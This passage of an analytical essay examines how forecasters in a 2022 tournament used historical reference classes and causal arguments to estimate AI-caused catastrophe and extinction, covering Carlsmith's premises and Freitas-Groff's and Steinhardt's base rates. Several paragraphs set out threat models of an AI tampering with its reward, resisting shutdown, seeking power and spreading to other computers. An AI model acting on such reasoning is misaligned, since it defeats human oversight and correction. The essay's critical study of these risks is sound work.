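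A forecaster can accept the military argument without believing in AGI. Team 340 thought that even narrow AI could be dangerous if people used it around nuclear material and pathogens, or to run food supplies and power grids. But the argument supports a higher forecast for catastrophe much more than for extinction. The superforecasters' median probability that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, whatever started the war, was 4%, compared with 0.074% for extinction. On those figures, an AI that made nuclear war more likely would add about 50 times as much to the probability of catastrophe as to that of extinction.

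Supply chains raise a similar problem of scale. A forecaster in Team 337 wrote that an AI would only need strong control over logistics to do major harm, "as recent misadventures from COVID have shown". The pandemic did show how quickly a shortage in one country can stop factories in another. But the virus and the shortages together killed well under 1% of humanity, and the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is 10%. To reach that threshold, the forecaster has to assume that an AI would keep supplies blocked on purpose, whereas in 2020 nearly everyone was trying to restore them. That is a reasonable assumption about a hostile AI, but the pandemic provides no evidence for it. Even if an AI did this, the people who depend least on trade would be the most likely to survive.

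The argument about companies concerns whether people would take precautions. A member of Team 341 saw significant risk in large corporations developing AI mainly for profit. Team 337 worried about people, nations and corporations that seek short-term profit at the expense of future generations. It also thought people might discount the threat because it sounds strange, or because cancer and car accidents are more pressing. The teams gave no examples, but leaded petrol and cigarettes would fit, since companies sold both for decades after doctors had warned about them.

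A forecaster should compare these with cases in which people held back. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, was worried about AI, but he mentions several such cases in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have not cloned humans. Nobody in the tournament seems to have counted both kinds of case, which is necessary to calculate a base rate.

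Team 341 argued that "all it takes is one careless actor". If so, the number of companies matters more than how the average company behaves. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1% chance of releasing a disastrous system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming that their failures are independent and that the other 19 can't contain the damage. Carlsmith's cases of restraint mostly involve technologies that few organisations could build, so they may offer little reassurance if AGI becomes cheap to build.

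### Did any of these records include an extinction?

The higher forecasts did not rest on any historical records. A forecaster could build proper reference classes for AI test scores or, with more work, for companies that ignored known dangers. These would help her estimate particular steps towards extinction, but the records contain no case in which the last step happened. The nearest candidate is the disappearance of other species after more intelligent ones arrived. Some participants raised this comparison in a later project, but it does not appear in the tournament rationales that Hadshar quotes.

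The records of progress can explain only part of a high forecast. The AI specialists who later answered the institute's survey had given a median forecast of 2% for extinction by 2100 in the tournament. When asked in the survey to assume AGI by 2070, they gave a median of 6%. A forecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 because of Minerva and faster chips would still need another reason to choose 6% rather than 0.6%.

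Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. If the record of fast progress had set these people apart, they would presumably have expected unusually fast progress in the next few years too. Their views about what an advanced AI would do, which came from arguments about causes, probably mattered more.

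### Self-improvement and resistance to shutdown

Several teams described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to design a better version of itself, which then does the same. Team 336 expected the process to begin at about human intelligence and end with a system "perfectly capable of designing all kinds of ways to exterminate us". Team 343 added that the AI could improve without waiting for new hardware, by spreading to computers already connected to the internet and finding ways to get more intelligence from the same amount of computing.

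The speed of this cycle depends on whether each redesign makes the next one easier. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so the total never reaches four years, however many redesigns there are. If instead the easy improvements run out and each redesign takes 10% longer than the last, ten redesigns take about 32 years, which leaves people plenty of time to react. No AI had gone through such a cycle without human researchers by 2022, so participants had no record of which pattern was more realistic.

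If the fast version is right, it answers many of the arguments for low forecasts. For instance, the difficulty of reaching remote villages applies to weapons that people know how to build, but may not apply to others. The higher forecasts therefore relied heavily on this argument, even though people had observed little of the process it describes.

The AI expert in Team 341 suggested why an AI that had become able to kill everyone through self-improvement might do so. Developers train many systems by giving them a numerical reward for good performance, and a capable enough AI might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the work. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, and the AI would know this. To protect its reward, it would have to stop them from interfering, which the expert thought would probably be catastrophic for humanity. The team also suggested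 that the AI might convert all available matter into computers to store an ever larger reward number.

The step from tampering to conflict is the weakest. The argument assumes that the AI cares about reward far into the future, and that stopping people is the only way to protect it. A system that cared only about the next hour, or judged a fight too risky, might tamper and then let people switch it off.

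Carlsmith makes a more general version of the argument that does not depend on rewards. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so an AI with a faulty goal would have a reason to seek power. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup. If he is right about that difference, past industrial accidents are poor guides to an AI catastrophe.

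### Carlsmith's calculation

To estimate a probability, Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The AI systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Such a system is "misaligned" if it seeks power in ways nobody intended, because of a problem with its goals.

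| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
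| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid even though the premises are related, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. That assumption is hard to keep to. By premise 5, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. If she forgets this and answers 10%, as she might for today's world, the product of the first five probabilities falls from 5.4% to 1.4%.

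Hadshar's comparison of published estimates includes a figure of about 14%, which multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four premises, alongside the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's 14% is the probability that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, while the tournament experts' 12% is the probability that any use of AI, including deliberate misuse by humans, causes more than 800 million deaths by 2100. Carlsmith equates $1 trillion to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. An AI could do $1 trillion of damage by stealing money, without killing anyone.

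The full product of about 5% isn't a probability of extinction either. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include people surviving under the permanent control of machines, which the tournament would not have counted as extinction. Carlsmith also notes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for that.

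He was not very attached to the numbers. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a month before the tournament, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also checked his answer with a shorter version of the argument, which had three premises at 65%, 35% and 20% and again gave about 5%. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

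The tournament gave participants Carlsmith's estimate as background, which may have anchored some of them. In a comment under Hadshar's post, one participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast using their own numbers. History can inform individual premises in such a forecast, as when Carlsmith cites climate change as a reason to be pessimistic about international cooperation, but the chain of premises does not come from history.

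### Do long chains of reasoning make bad forecasts?

The same participant suspected that the method tends to produce answers of around 5% whatever the subject. People who can't properly imagine each step may fall back on probabilities not far from 50%, and multiplying several of those always gives a small number. Six answers of 60%, for example, give 4.7%, which is close to Carlsmith's result. Carlsmith acknowledges the related problem that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so an author can lower the final probability just by dividing the argument into more premises. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%. If this happened, his estimate may be too low.

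In 2023 the institute ran an eight-week follow-up with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that three of the sceptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. One participant, asked for the best sceptical arguments, described the case for extinction as several steps of vaguely worded reasoning with no direct evidence, and added, "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong".

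That is an outside view of the argument itself, based on how often past predictions that rested on many untested steps came true. Another participant gave the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000. Nobody in the project appears to have made a longer list, so "often" could mean 60% or 99%, and the difference matters. If 99% of such arguments fail, the remaining 1% is still more than twice the superforecasters' median for extinction. Carlsmith partly shares the worry. He admits to a sense that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, and says he tried to allow for this in his numbers.

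A concerned participant pointed out that survival can also be described as a chain of events. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while many concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has three items and a forecaster gives every item 60%, multiplying them gives a 21.6% chance of extinction from the first list and a 21.6% chance of survival from the second. A forecaster whose probabilities were consistent would get the same answer from either list. In practice people seem to treat whatever they don't list as the normal course of events, so much of the disagreement comes from which list they choose.

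Concerned participants also replied that relying closely on reference classes makes less sense for AI than for most subjects. They argued that if AI will change the world as much as they expect, no past event is similar enough to be a useful comparison, and the only way to argue for a break with precedent is to explain what would cause it. This argument is correct but limited. A forecaster in 1938 who relied on the record of earlier explosives would have given almost no chance to a bomb that could destroy a city. The physicists who expected such a bomb reasoned from causes, in several steps.

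But the physicists could test many of their steps. They had measured fission by 1939 and produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942, three years before the first bomb. In 2022 nobody had comparable measurements of the steps that mattered most for AI extinction, such as runaway self-improvement and determined resistance to shutdown. The need to argue from causes is a good reason to consider probabilities well above zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 1% and 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics in the 2023 project, but that they expected to change their forecasts if real systems displayed the dangerous abilities that the theories predicted.

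## What probability does each historical class give?

Tournament participants seldom turned their historical comparisons into numbers, but two analysts made such calculations in 2023, after the tournament had ended. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects estimates of how often extinction has followed events that somewhat resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Jacob Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* counts the wars, famines and epidemics that killed a large share of humanity.

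### Five classes and two averages

Freitas-Groff gives a probability of extinction over fifty years for each of five classes. Each class contains several rival estimates, which he combines using two kinds of average, giving more weight to those he finds plausible.

| Class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | Animals that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.69% | 0.524% |
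| Earlier threatening inventions | Inventions that might once have seemed able to kill everyone | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and deaths from them | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Harm from AI systems to date | Recorded deaths, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and others | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

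The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

In the species class, the choice of average alone changes the result about thirteenfold. When Freitas-Groff also averaged across the classes, he got 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

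The arithmetic mean suits a forecaster who thinks one of the estimates is correct but doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the estimates are rough measurements of the same quantity, because one that is ten times too high then cancels one that is ten times too low. Freitas-Groff's estimates differ mostly because they count different things, which favours the arithmetic mean. But a few high estimates then determine most of the result, so whether they belong in the class matters a great deal.

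The row for AI systems looks wrong because its geometric mean exceeds its arithmetic mean, which can't happen when both use the same numbers. Several of the estimates were zero, and any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros with the smallest positive estimate when calculating it but left them in the arithmetic mean. With the same replacement, the arithmetic mean would be about 0.16%. He also lists a maximum of 0.104%, which is below the geometric mean. That is his ten-year maximum, so he probably copied the wrong figure.

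### Species that met a more capable one

Freitas-Groff gave this class the most weight. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them, as did 67% of genera (groups of related species). These rates are alarming if AI would affect humans the way humans affected megafauna.

Freitas-Groff thought other species were relevant too. Other apes are also cleverer than most animals, and as far as he knows none has driven another species to extinction. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape reduces the 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate reduces it to 0.11%. All three figures are based on the same number of extinctions and differ only in how clever an animal has to be to enter the class. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that humans are also the most intelligent of these animals, which is a reason to take the 50% more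 seriously.

Speed is another difficulty, because humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna and presumably exterminated almost nothing in their first fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to the assumption that an AI would cause extinctions as slowly as humans did, and the rest to the assumption that in fifty years it would perform as much computation as all human brains had by the time of the extinctions, and do as much damage. Elsewhere in the document he gives the two averages for this class as 8.24% and 0.907%, instead of 6.69% and 0.524%. He describes the work as rough, which seems fair.

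A reader commenting on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested a closer match, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. They competed with our ancestors for the same food and land, as an AI might compete with us. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought *Homo sapiens* might have wiped out one of about 18 species in the genus, the Neanderthals, which gives around 5.6%. He left the figure out because the evidence was so unclear. Climate change may have caused most of the other extinctions, and some species disappeared partly by interbreeding with ours.

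Steinhardt also studied extinct mammals, and the extinction rates in his tables vary widely with the group chosen for comparison. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 79% of species weighing over a tonne died out, but only 10% of those weighing 10 to 50 kilograms. The loss was 67% in Australasia and 5% in southern Africa and Arabia. A forecaster would start from 36% if they compared people with animals of similar weight, but from 5% if they used animals from the continent where humans evolved.

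Neither match makes sense without a reason why weight or place should matter for AI. Steinhardt explains the difference between continents by noting that African mammals evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences, while Australian mammals met skilled hunters suddenly. He adds that most predators never exterminate their prey because they starve once it becomes scarce, whereas humans could keep hunting a rare animal because they had other food. An AI would not depend on people for food either, and people have had no time to adapt to it, so the higher figures seem more relevant. But this is a causal argument, so a forecaster who uses it to choose the class is no longer taking a purely outside view.

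### Inventions that did not kill everyone

For the second class, Freitas-Groff picked from a list of historic inventions those he could imagine causing a disaster on the scale of extinction. None had caused one, so the observed rate is zero, but few people would conclude that the next such invention is perfectly safe.

To get a positive number, he began with a prior, which is a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs before looking at the record. He used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common choice for people who want to assume very little. It has the same effect as starting the count with half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, there are 0.5 extinctions in *n* + 1 cases, so the estimate for the next invention is

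0.5 / (*n* + 1)

With no inventions, this gives 50%. With 7 inventions it gives 0.5/8, or about 6%, and with 81 it gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The last two figures are roughly the highest and lowest of Freitas-Groff's estimates for this class, which differ because he counted threatening inventions in different ways. Counting each one separately gave the lowest estimate, while grouping similar inventions gave 5%. To get the highest, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies seem capable of causing extinction and applied that share to the past.

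Oddly, the more past inventions an analyst finds frightening, the lower the risk they will calculate for AI, because humanity survived all of them. An analyst who finds only nuclear weapons frightening has a single case, and the formula gives 25%.

The probability also depends on the prior. Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, is just as reasonable and gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 11% for 7 inventions and 1.2% for 81. Both are nearly twice the earlier estimates.

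Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the risk from each such invention could be before humanity's survival became very surprising. If each of 81 inventions had a 5.5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.945⁸¹, or about 1%. With only 7 inventions, a 48% risk from each would give the same chance of survival. The record is good evidence against the view that alarming inventions usually cause extinction, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Freitas-Groff thought his estimates for this class were probably too high, because they start from even odds and don't account for humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

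### Known threats, AI accidents and faulty products

The lowest figures in the table come from dangers that scientists can study, such as asteroids. The largest estimate in that class is for bioterrorism. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks gives a chance of about one in 90,000 per year that an attack kills eight billion people, or 0.056% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff expected the class to underestimate the risk from AI, because an asteroid has no goals and can't pursue survivors. He also said it might overestimate the risk, because researchers have good evidence that a large enough asteroid could kill everyone, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI.

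He found the record of AI accidents nearly useless for this purpose, though it seems closer to the subject. AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen recorded incidents, and more reasonably in fewer than ten. He fitted several mathematical curves to the data and used their extreme ends to estimate the probability of eight billion deaths. The normal curve gave a probability of zero, while the Pareto curve, which allows for occasional enormous events, gave up to 0.01% per year. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data.

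The probability given by the class of faulty products depends on which event is treated as equivalent to extinction. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. More data on cars or meat would not help anyone choose between these figures.

### Allowing for the chance that nobody builds it

Freitas-Groff assumes for all his figures that superhuman AI exists. The tournament's main questions were about extinction by 2100 and did not include this assumption, so a forecaster has to multiply his figures by the chance that someone builds such a system in time.

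The superforecasters in the institute's later survey gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying by this probability reduces the species figure from 6.69% to 0.87% with the arithmetic mean, and from 0.524% to 0.07% with the geometric mean. The conversion is rough because AGI is not necessarily superhuman, it might arrive between 2070 and 2100, and a system built in 2070 would have thirty years rather than fifty to do harm by 2100. Freitas-Groff's summary describes his results as the risk "by 2070", which is correct only if superhuman AI already existed when he was writing.

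A forecaster can also use past cases to estimate when AGI will arrive. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors method starts from how often earlier technological projects succeeded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century. Here too, the result depends on how a case is defined, because the forecaster must decide what counts as one attempt. It also depends on how fast the resources for AI research are growing.

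Freitas-Groff separately estimated how much of the world's resources superhuman AI would control. He based these estimates on the share of land that humans occupy, the share of wealth that governments and companies hold, and similar figures. The results ranged from 5% to 60%, far above those for extinction. The difference makes sense because history contains many examples of one group taking over resources and none of human extinction. Freitas-Groff also noted that AI could control a large share of resources while people still decided what it did.

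### Events that killed a tenth of humanity

Catastrophes on the tournament's scale have happened before. Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. Eleven of them began after 1500, which gives a probability of about 2% per year.

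He extrapolated the rate of larger events from the death tolls. These roughly followed Zipf's law, under which an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, so events that kill 10% of humanity should occur at a rate of about 0.2% per year, or once in five centuries.

If the chance is 0.2% every year and the years are independent, the probability of no such event in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 0.998⁷⁸, or 85.5%, so the probability of at least one is 14.5%.

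The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9%. This is lower than Steinhardt's historical figure, but the two use different definitions. The tournament required the deaths to occur within five years, while Steinhardt allowed up to ten. The Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed 14.9% of humanity over eight years. If the deaths were evenly spread, about 9.3% died in any five of those years, which is below the tournament's 10% threshold.

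The 0.2% is also an extrapolation rather than a count. Steinhardt's list has only two events that killed more than 10% of humanity, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, and both happened before 1500. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% per year, or 7.5% over 78 years. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than that.

Steinhardt's higher rate combines two periods. He took the frequency of events from the years since 1500, but the pattern of severity is based partly on the two great plagues, which came earlier. The deadliest of the eleven later events was the Second World War, which killed 3.1%. Under Zipf's law, about a third of the eleven should have been at least that deadly, but only one was. Eleven events are too few to prove that the pattern has changed, but the 14.5% depends on the assumption that it stayed the same.

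Neither period is clearly the better guide. Steinhardt suspected that historians have missed many older disasters, since the recorded number jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. They probably missed few events that killed a tenth of humanity, but the ancient death tolls are partly guesswork. The decades since about 1950 have been unusually calm. Steinhardt's longer list has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, and for major wars the counts were five and one. He credited better food production and American dominance, and worried that American dominance might not last. He also considered measuring time by economic growth instead of years. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so on that measure catastrophes should now be far more frequent, but he saw no sign of this in his data.

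AI caused none of these events, so the 14.5% doesn't directly measure the risk of AI catastrophe that the tournament asked about. In the published version, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt uses the historical rate to put the chance of an event killing a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years at 5%, then adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement. He notes that new technologies have not caused catastrophes of this size, which should lower the estimate. But he thinks AI resembles the causes of past catastrophes, since it can copy itself and adapt like a germ, and could coordinate like an army.

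Steinhardt's draft ends with notes, left out of the published version, in which he and his correspondents tried out classes for extinction itself. One note gives 10%, based on comparing AI both with things that are smarter than individual people, such as governments, and with things that evolve quickly, such as viruses. Another gives 2% based on much the same comparison. A third gives 5.4% for extinction from AI by 2050, starting from the claim that a typical species has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. In his main text, Steinhardt gives the normal rate as about one extinction per species every million years, a thousand times lower. It would be unfair to hold discarded notes against him, but they show how easily a careful person can reach very different numbers.

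### Does any class fit?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class. They accept that the fit between a class and a new case is always a matter of degree. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its next one. Insurers can choose between several groups of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the group, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify, and Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

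Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI well beyond that. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as classes, because none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff avoids the first question by assuming that the AI exists. The fate of other species is perhaps slightly informative about the second. But his results support their general point, since his highest arithmetic mean is over 1,200 times his lowest, compared with a 20% difference for car insurance.

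They make an exception for asteroids. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. Freitas-Groff extrapolates from AI accidents in the same way, but from a handful of deaths instead of thousands of impacts, and without a physical law that connects small accidents with large ones.

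Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record could make up for a missing class. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts should be enough, but that is still far more than the tournament's 172 questions could provide.

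They object to governments using these probabilities. A policy such as restricting the open release of AI models burdens people who may not share the fear, and they think a government should give those people a better reason than a guess. They don't object to forecasts as academic work or as help for private companies, and they agree that past disasters can offer insights that don't need to be expressed as numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview whose authors take the danger seriously, also acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

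Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people make predictions about unprecedented events anyway, and that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible". Nuclear war doesn't have a clear reference class either, but forecasters still learn something by asking what would make it more likely. Hickman also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in December 2021 and 70% by February 11, when some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

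The example shows that forecasters can do well without an obvious class, but states have invaded their neighbours many times, and this question had an answer within weeks. Hickman's argument about clarity is stronger, since two people who say "one in a million" and "10%" at least know that they disagree. It doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that neither person has good grounds for the number. Hickman partly concedes their point by advising policymakers to pay less attention to the exact probabilities than to the early signs of danger that forecasters identify.

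### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this use of history long before the tournament. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) discusses experiments on how people plan. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by relying on that answer instead of their plans.

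Yudkowsky accepts the advice for essays, where each new case resembles hundreds of earlier ones. But he objects that people cite these experiments to dismiss arguments about events that are nothing like essays. He says they pick a class, call it the outside view, and treat any further discussion of causes as a sign of bias.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis", and gives three classes for an AI that improves itself. One critic grouped it with predictions that a new world is coming, which by the critic's count have never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to rare jumps in economic growth rates, such as those that came with the start of farming and of industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design,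 after which very little went on as before. People can defend each of these classes, and the choice determines the forecast. Yudkowsky suspected that people often settle on the conclusion first and then look for a class that supports it.

Hanson replied in the comments that the description was unfair, because he had kept debating the subject with Yudkowsky long after making his projection. He also saw no sharp distinction between the outside and inside views. He said the outside view relies on simple features that have proved useful in many cases, while the inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about concepts such as intelligence. He thought it sensible to ask how well each concept had worked before. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that he had done so in the original post.

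Freitas-Groff answers both objections. He agrees that a reference class should not settle the question, and recommends starting from one and then adjusting for arguments about causes. This is good advice, but the starting point still strongly affects the result. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. She ends at about 42% if she starts from the species class's arithmetic mean of 6.69%, at 5% if she starts from its geometric mean, and at 0.05% if she starts from the arithmetic mean for known threats.

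On reference class tennis, he argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given probability. The only class he found that gives a probability of extinction well above 50% is the megafauna, and only if humans are the sole example of an intelligent species. Anyone who puts the risk that high has to rely on that one case or on arguments about causes.

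He was less successful at narrowing the rest. His overall range for extinction runs from one in 10,000 to one in six, and he admits that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". The exercise lowered his estimate of extinction risk, but he said his final probabilities were still higher than those he had calculated from reference classes.

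## Did the choice of class account for the gap in forecasts?

The tournament's figures suggest that disagreement over the records participants cited explains only part of the eightfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for AI extinction, and probably a small part. The choice of reference class could easily produce a gap that large, since even the type of average used changes Freitas-Groff's estimate based on other species thirteenfold.

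Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A researcher would have to note which past cases each forecaster relied on, then check whether those who used different cases gave different probabilities. Hadshar did not match arguments to individual forecasts, which would be hard because teams wrote the rationales.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with the earlier contest that produced the superforecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, they had a language model score more than 55,000 of the contest's written explanations on sixty patterns of reasoning. One pattern covers the use of past data, including forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate from it. The combined scores predicted forecasters' accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.51.

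The same method could work on the individual comments from 2022, but it would need new categories. The existing ones record whether a forecaster used past cases, but not which kind, such as extinct mammals or failed predictions. Until someone does this work, any link between the records and the forecasts is an inference, although the published medians allow some rough tests of it.

### From catastrophe to extinction

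The record of human survival bears mainly on whether an AI that had killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. If the groups disagreed mostly because of that record, they should differ most over how likely that is. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough measure of how likely the group thought it was.

| Date | Superforecasters' extinction median as a share of their catastrophe median | Experts' share | Experts' share divided by superforecasters' | Experts' catastrophe median divided by superforecasters' |
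|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5.7% | 5.7 | 35 |
| 2050 | 4.1% | 22% | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The gap in extinction forecasts is the product of the last two columns. For 2100 that is 1.4 × 5.6, or about 8. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about catastrophe, so the survival record cannot explain most of it.

The choice of class might explain more of the gap for 2050, when the groups differed almost as much over the step from catastrophe to extinction as over catastrophe itself. But remote places such as the Sahara will be about as hard to reach in 2050 as in 2100, while the share of catastrophes ending in extinction implied by the superforecasters' forecasts more than quadruples between those dates. They were presumably thinking about how capable AI would have become, and using the record of human survival only as a guide to what weaker systems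 could do. The 2030 forecasts are so small that rounding could change the shares for that year a lot.

Superforecasters also gave extinction a much higher share of catastrophe risk for AI than for other dangers. For nuclear weapons, their median for extinction by 2100 was about 2% of their median for catastrophe. The share was about 9% for asteroids and other natural causes, and below 1% for diseases, which the organisers asked about in a separate survey. A forecaster who put AI in a class with past wars and plagues would have given it a share closer to these. The superforecasters seem to have accepted the argument, made by participants with higher forecasts, that AI differs from a plague in ways that matter for survival.

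All these shares are ratios of medians, which can mislead. If three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 1% respectively, the median for extinction is 45% of the median for catastrophe. But the forecasters' own shares are 90%, 1% and 10%, so the median share is only 10%. The individual forecasts are public, so someone could run a better test by calculating each participant's own share.

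### Assuming that AGI arrives

If the groups disagreed mainly because of the record of failed predictions about AI, the gap should nearly disappear once everyone assumes that AGI arrives. The organisers' survey after the tournament allowed that comparison. They also asked about transformative AI, which they defined as AI in a world whose economic output in one year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

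| Assumption | Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio between the forecasts for 2100 only from about nine to six, and the gap in percentage points grows from just under 2 to 5. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do after it arrived.

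A rough calculation supports this. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and catastrophe a 1% chance if it did, which accounts for 0.13 percentage points of their 0.225% forecast. The other 0.095 points or so must come from the 87% of cases in which AGI does not arrive by then, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. If they had adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI and changed nothing else, their forecast would have risen to about 0.29%, still about a seventh of the experts' 2%. Medians need not combine in this way, but the error would have to be very large to change the result.

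The ratio was only 3 under the assumption of transformative AI, because the experts' forecast was half what it was under the assumption of AGI. They may have taken 15% annual economic growth as a sign that AI was still working for people. Or the difference may be due to chance, since only 23 experts answered these questions, compared with 78 superforecasters.

More surprisingly, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction after AGI was three times as high for 2200 as for 2100, while the experts' forecast was only one percentage point higher. The two groups' forecasts for 2200 therefore differed by only about a factor of two. This suggests that they disagreed more about how quickly AGI would lead to extinction than about whether it ever would. Past cases might have influenced their judgement about speed, since most large changes in history took generations, but the survey didn't include a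 question about reasons.

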